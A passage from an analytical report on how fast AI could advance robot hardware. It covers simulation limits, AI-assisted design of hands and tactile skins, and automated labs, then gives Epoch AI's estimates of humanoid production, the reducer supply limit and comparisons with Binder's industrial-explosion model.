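Even so, the hand that ranked first in simulation also did best in real tests. This three-fingered design could turn 15 of 17 real objects, while a four-fingered hand and a human-like one could each turn only three. A simulator that ranks designs correctly can let researchers build far fewer prototypes, even if the speeds it predicts are wrong.

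Checking simulated forces is difficult without real measurements. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) compares simulated positions with real ones but has no real contact force data. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) recommends checking simulators against problems with exact mathematical answers, because a robot may fail at a task for reasons unrelated to the simulator. But its rotation tests assume zero friction, since no exact friction formula covers turning objects of every shape.

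None of these errors concerns wear, where a small mistake can change the answer a great deal. Li and colleagues' muscles lasted at least seven times as long at 35 volts per micrometre as at 50. If their lifetime follows a power law between those points, it falls at least this steeply:

lifetime ∝ 1 ÷ (voltage ÷ film thickness)^5.5

A film 10% thinner than planned would then last at most 56% as long. A simulation with only the thickness wrong could therefore badly overestimate how long the muscle would last.

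A simulation could also leave out something important. Li and colleagues found that the conductive paste between the wire and the muscle affected lifetime by up to 500%, although earlier researchers had paid it little attention. This is good evidence for Wiseman's view, because nobody would have included the paste in a simulation without first suspecting that it mattered. A superintelligent AI might suspect this sooner, but it would still need to test the pastes to find out which lasts longest.

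### Parts that software designed

Some software-designed parts have already worked as physical hardware. The optimised actuator is 18.6% lighter than a comparable commercial one and has a rated torque of 35.7 newton-metres per kilogram. The larger actuators in the KAIST arm can sustain about the same torque per kilogram for 30 minutes, so the software has produced a good actuator but not a new kind of actuator.

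*OpenTac* (Slepyan, Bethala et al., 2026) describes software that automates the design of touch-sensitive skins. A user can supply a drawing, a 3D model or a written request, such as one for a star-shaped sensor 5 cm across. The software then lays out the sensors and wiring and produces the manufacturing files. The team made 31 skins for robot fingers, palms, grippers and feet, and all worked.

Each skin has soft bumps over small groups of pressure sensors. A sideways push tilts a bump, which presses harder on the sensors on one side, so the skin can measure sideways force as well as pressure. An AI language model interprets written requests, but ordinary software does most of the design. The software can't yet fit a skin to a surface that curves in two directions, such as a rounded fingertip.

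Other software helps choose materials. *i-Tac* (2026) describes a method for working out which mixture of printing materials will give a sensor's gel the desired clarity and softness. Its designers printed gels to imitate existing camera-based touch sensors, then measured how closely the gels matched those sensors.

AI can also do much of the work of designing a complete hand. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Task2Hand*, had a general-purpose AI agent write all the code and generate 74 candidate hands. People said what the hand should do and settled trade-offs that the tests couldn't decide. The agent checked first whether each hand's parts collided, then whether it could hold an object, and only later spent time training it to turn one. To keep testing cheap, the team ordered the checks as far as possible by

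cost of the check ÷ chance that it rejects a design

with the lowest number first. For example, a one-minute check that rejects half of all designs scores 2, while an hour-long check that rejects 90% scores 67, so the quick check should come first.

The final hand turned a six-sided block successfully 45.6% of the time, compared with 37.3% for LEAP, a widely used research hand. Wang and colleagues built a prototype, but these success rates come from simulation. After revisions made with the full set of checks, the hand could still catch an object in 164 of 165 trials, compared with only 14 after revisions made without the full set. Evidently, using present AI to improve a working design can ruin it.

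People still do some of the work of preparing a design for manufacture. In *Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* (2026), after the software produced a design, people had to separate fused joints, check clearances and add motor holders. Better AI should remove most of the delay this causes, since the work happens on a computer.

All these parts use known motors, materials and ways of sensing. They support Binder's view that AI could speed up the refinement of robot bodies, but they are weak evidence that AI could invent a muscle or skin that works in a new way.

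### Automated laboratories

New materials usually need experiments, and automated laboratories can run these much faster than people. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a search for a catalyst that helps turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. Robots made metal powders, equipment tested 30 catalysts in two hours, and an algorithm learned from the results. The team found a record-breaking catalyst in five weeks instead of an estimated 60, a 12-fold speedup, though nobody ran the slower search to check the estimate. The speedup may also be smaller for some robot materials, because a test can measure what a catalyst produces within hours but can't show that quickly whether a robot's skin will survive a year.

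*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collects figures from biology and chemistry. One robotic system cut the time to make 20 compounds from 120 hours to 72. Another, which handled 16 samples at a time, ran 688 experiments in eight days. A person would have needed nearly a year, at half a day per experiment. A protein-engineering project took six months, partly because of shipping delays, and its researchers thought better planning could have cut this to two months.

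From such cases, Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that present AI could roughly double the pace of research. Future AI might make thinking up to 100 times as fast and physical work up to 25 times as fast. If each takes half the time today:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5 ÷ 25) = 40

This is 20 times the maximum speedup from faster thinking alone. But the eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted doubted that AI could speed up the design and running of experiments that much. Experiments on living cells have to wait for the cells to grow, just as tests of how a robot's skin ages have to wait for it to age.

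Fast experiments also need careful checking. A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, became known for making 43 supposedly new materials. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that the journal *Nature* later corrected the paper reporting them, and argues that nobody should now treat the 43 as a settled discovery.

Researchers who work on robot parts have been slow to adopt this kind of automation. Li and colleagues say they are the first to apply the idea of a self-driving laboratory to robot actuators, and people still make the muscles that their robot tests. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) reports that only a few hundred of the 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of scientific instrument have automated versions. An automated centrifuge costs $80,000, compared with $2,000 for a normal one.

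The startup Medra AI therefore wants general-purpose robot arms to use ordinary laboratory equipment. Its founder, Michelle Lee, expects robots to match human dexterity in five to ten years. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, told Nautilus that laboratory work needs dexterity that robots don't come close to having. If he is right, a fully automated laboratory for developing robot hands would need the same hands it was built to develop. In the meantime, people could do that work under AI direction, but only at human speed.

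### Engineering or new science?

Binder answers that designs can improve during a build-out that would take several years anyway. Companies would deploy several kinds of robot, and the AI operating each one could report exactly what had gone wrong and help redesign it.

In that case, every working robot would also provide data on how its parts wear. *PHD-Hand* (2026) reports testing one prototype for about 200 hours, during which two drive rods broke. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would collect 20,000 hours of data a day, and could compare 20 different skins by fitting each to 50 robots.

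But no one can learn from a fleet how a skin holds up after a year until some of the robots are a year old. If the number of robots doubled every year, a fault that took a year to appear would by then be in twice as many robots. Parts that are easy to replace, such as Tesla's proposed sensing glove, would make such faults cheaper to fix.

A part must also be good enough to put on a working robot before it can be tested in use. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether ordinary engineering could always produce better robots. Lee points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet nobody can build a machine that matches a bird's efficiency and lands on a branch. A self-healing finger might likewise need a different kind of technology, which could take decades to develop. Cotra thinks highly intelligent AI might skip today's robots and direct laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological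 machines instead. Neither estimates how many experiments this would take.

Without such an estimate, we couldn't predict when the hardware would be ready even if we knew the speed-up accurately. If people would need 30 years to develop a component, the eightfold speed-up in the illustration would cut this to less than four years, which might fit within Binder's build-out. A twofold speed-up would cut it to 15 years, and robots would have to do without the component for most of that time.

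Fingertip skins mainly need to last longer and fit curved surfaces, which looks like the kind of engineering Binder describes. Wiseman's argument is stronger for artificial muscles, because nobody knows how many rounds it would take to make them strong enough to replace motors throughout a hand.

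## How quickly could capable robots be built in large numbers?

A robot hand that works well in a laboratory can't replace many people until factories have made millions of copies. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI assumes that robots become able to do most manual tasks and that buyers therefore want as many as they can get. It then estimates how fast factories and their suppliers could expand.

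### How many robots do factories make now?

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If output kept doubling about every six months, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Epoch AI doesn't trust this trend. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, because customers use them for inspection and security.

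Humanoid output has kept growing at nearly the same pace in 2026. The market tracker Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026). A second tracker expects about 60,000 for the year (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Shipments were 16,000 in 2025, so these forecasts imply a doubling time of six to seven months.

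But few of these robots do manual work. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports Counterpoint's figures for the first half of the year, in which about a third of the robots went into entertainment, 27% into research and data collection, 12.8% into manufacturing and 4.9% into logistics. That makes fewer than 4,000 robots in factories and warehouses. The rival tracker puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, though "commercial" may include greeting visitors at a theme park. The count is also disputed, because the largest maker, AgiBot, includes robots on wheels, which its competitor Unitree doesn't accept as humanoids.

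### What wartime production suggests

If robots became good enough to replace manual workers, demand for them would jump. Epoch AI estimates how factories might respond by looking at how much wars have sped up production of complicated goods. The last column divides the growth during each war by the growth before it.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
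| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

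The cases it considers most comparable give an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2. Wheeled-robot output that doubles every 3.5 years grows 1.22-fold a year. Multiplying that growth factor by 1.4 would raise it to 1.7, so output would double in about 16 months.

For humanoids, Epoch's scenario has growth slowing to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 a year. Demand then surges. Doubling every nine months means growing about 2.5-fold a year, which the wartime accelerations would raise to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years:

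slow case: 200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million a year

fast case: 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million a year

Epoch AI rounds this to between 10 and 30 million. That could be too high, because the comparison includes governments at war, which could order car makers to build tanks. It could also be too low, because a robot that replaced manual labour might be worth far more to its makers than any of these products.

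If robots turn out to need a new kind of component, synthetic rubber is the most useful case, because the United States had to build that industry from almost nothing, which took four years even with huge government spending. Suppose a new artificial muscle worked, and its makers could at first supply enough for 1,000 robots a year. If they expanded as fast as the rubber industry did, they could supply enough for about 470,000 robots a year after four years. A hardware leap could therefore delay robots twice, first while researchers develop the part and then while suppliers learn to make it in bulk.

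### How long a robot factory takes

Output can't rise far above its trend until new factories open. According to Epoch AI, building a new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months in China, more often 10 to 12, and over two years in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months.

Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, built the last cars on its old line in early May 2026, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Tesla cleared the line in 46 days and announced its first production-quality robots in October, less than six months after the last cars.

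Tesla gave no figure for how many Optimus robots it had made. The line should eventually produce a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that rate, with some 10,000 parts and production details still to sort out (*Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии*, 2026). In December he was aiming for volume production in the last quarter of 2027 (Infobae, *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos*, 2026). Reaching the planned rate could therefore take at least twice as long as installing the line.

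Tesla is also building a larger robot factory in Texas. Klender reported in *Tesla prepares to expand Giga Texas with new Optimus production plant* that crews were levelling the ground in November 2025. The steel frame was nearly complete eleven months later. Tesla plans to start production there in 2027, which would fit Epoch's estimate for Western factories. Musk's long-term target for the site is 10 million robots a year.

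Such targets deserve caution. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced in 2011 that it would have a million robots in its factories by 2014, but it had 40,000 by 2016, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It bases this on Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot factory, assuming that the factory reaches 6,000 robots a year, 60% of its target. When Epoch published its report, the factory was making 150 to 500 a year. Even at 500 a year per factory, 10 million robots would need 12 times as much space. If factories like this can make 6,000 a year, neither space nor labour would be a serious obstacle, since 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

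### Why reducers run short before cameras

Factories also need parts. To estimate how many robots the supply of each part would allow, Epoch AI divides the world's yearly output of that part by the number used in one fairly simple humanoid. The parts include three types of gear: planetary reducers for joints that bear heavy loads, such as the thighs; cycloidal reducers, which often go into elbows; and strain wave gears, which are more compact and suit wrists and fingers.

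planetary reducers: 3 million ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 robots

cycloidal reducers: 2 million ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 robots

strain wave gears: 12 million ÷ 12 per robot = 1 million robots

Reducers are the scarcest part, and the world's present supply is enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras and batteries are much more plentiful. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids with four each would use less than 0.1% of them. The world also makes 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. CSET says a typical humanoid needs 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, so that is enough for at least 500 million robots.

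Phones and cars already use cameras and batteries in enormous numbers, but precision reducers have had a much smaller market. A robot arm has six or seven driven joints, so all the arms built in 2025 needed at most about 4 million reducers. Half a million humanoids with 22 reducers each would need 11 million.

The limit of 500,000 humanoids a year is too high in one respect, because it assumes that no reducers go to other buyers. But suppliers can also expand. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of computer chips, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Epoch AI expects output to at least quadruple by 2030, and thinks a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. The supply of other parts would have to grow too. There are currently enough torque sensors and precise joint-angle sensors for only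 about 1.25 million humanoids, though public figures probably understate the supply.

These limits also depend on the robot's design. CSET considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot parts, because each company chooses its own. The robot maker Figure, for example, equates 100,000 robots with 3 million actuators, or 30 per robot, according to The Robot Report. Without a common design, suppliers can't count on large orders for any one part, so they have less reason to build new factories in advance.

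### What dexterous hands do to the limit

Hands with many motors would make reducers scarcer. Tesla's current humanoid appears to have roughly 50 actuators for its two hands combined, since TeslaMagz, describing a Tesla patent filing, counts 25 in each forearm. Epoch AI writes that there are roughly 50 per hand.

If each of those 50 actuators needed its own reducer, a humanoid with 22 reducers elsewhere would need 72, or about 3.3 times as many. This fits Epoch's conclusion that complex hands could triple demand. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears:

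12 million ÷ (12 + 50) ≈ 194,000 robots a year

Dexterous hands might let robots do more kinds of work, but they would cut the number of robots that could be built by more than half until suppliers caught up. Simpler hands with six motors each would need only 12 extra gears per robot, leaving the limit at 500,000 robots. Finger gears are also much smaller than those in other joints, so existing factories may not be equipped to make them. Warehouses and light manufacturing could use robots with simple grippers in the meantime.

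There was no clear sign of a reducer shortage by December 2026. Even 60,000 humanoids would use only about 12% of the world's planetary reducers. Magnets for motors have caused more trouble. Musk said in October that Chinese export restrictions had delayed Optimus by two to three months, and Teslarati quotes him: "We had robots with no arms." Dividing the world output of a part by the number each robot needs can miss this kind of shortage, because the magnets existed but Tesla couldn't get them.

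### How many by the end of 2030?

Epoch AI's estimates, which account for both factories and parts, are lower than the wartime comparison suggests. If demand surged at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of rapid growth. By the end of 2030, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year seems clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck, and probably robots with simple hands.

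Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI. In his model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the number of robots reaches 20 million after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight, if factories run around the clock. He considers this broadly comparable to Epoch's estimate, but his 20 million is the total number of robots, whereas Epoch's figures are rates of production.

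To compare Binder's figure with Epoch's, suppose production rises steadily from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 5 and 10 million over three years, then doubles in the fourth. By the end of that year, factories would have made between 12 and 22 million in total, so Binder's figure is near the top of what Epoch considers plausible. At the rates Epoch calls clearly achievable, the total would be only 4 to 7 million.

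The gap is wider than it looks, because Epoch's estimate covers the world and Binder's model only the United States. Several assumptions push his number up:

| Assumption | Epoch AI | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Human engineers, managers and factory workers | AI and robots, from the start |
| Who decides what to build | Ordinary companies | A planner who always chooses the best investments for growth |
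| Delay before a new factory opens | 6 months to over 2 years | None in the version that gives 20 million |
| Supply of parts | Checked part by part | Combined into 71 broad industries |
| Robots included | Humanoids | Any shape, at $30,000 each |

When Binder adds an average of about four to six months for construction, the time to double electricity output rises from 2.4 years to about four, and the robots would presumably come later too. His model can also miss shortages of specific parts because it groups many products into broad industries. The machinery industry doubles its output within months in the model, but reducers are just one of its many products. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that he could have missed such a shortage, though he was discussing computer chips.

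Epoch AI's timeline doesn't account for robots building robots or for how a superintelligent AI might direct the work. Replacing assembly-line workers with robots would make little difference by itself, because 120,000 people could already make 10 million robots a year. Robots would help more by building reducer factories faster, and AI would help more by solving problems like the 10,000 unfinished details on Tesla's line. Epoch AI expects robots to shorten its timeline only after the first few waves of production, because there would be too few of them before then.

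Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, in which factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, depends much more heavily on direction by AI. If Epoch's trends held through 2027, the world would be making about 1.4 million humanoids, four-legged robots and arms a year at the end of that year. Output would then have to grow almost ninefold during 2028 to match the scenario. That is nearly twice as fast as the growth in synthetic rubber production, the fastest of the wartime cases.

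Even 10 million robots a year would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. If they worked 20 hours a day at human speed, each year's robots could do the work of 25 million people on eight-hour shifts. At a third of human speed, they could do the work of about 8 million. If there are 2 billion manual workers and production keeps doubling every year after 2030, factories would have made enough robots to do the same amount of work by late 2036 at human speed, or by 2038 at a third of that speed, assuming none wore out.

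An industrial explosion could begin with far fewer, because automating manufacturing, as Binder argues, doesn't take a large number of robots.
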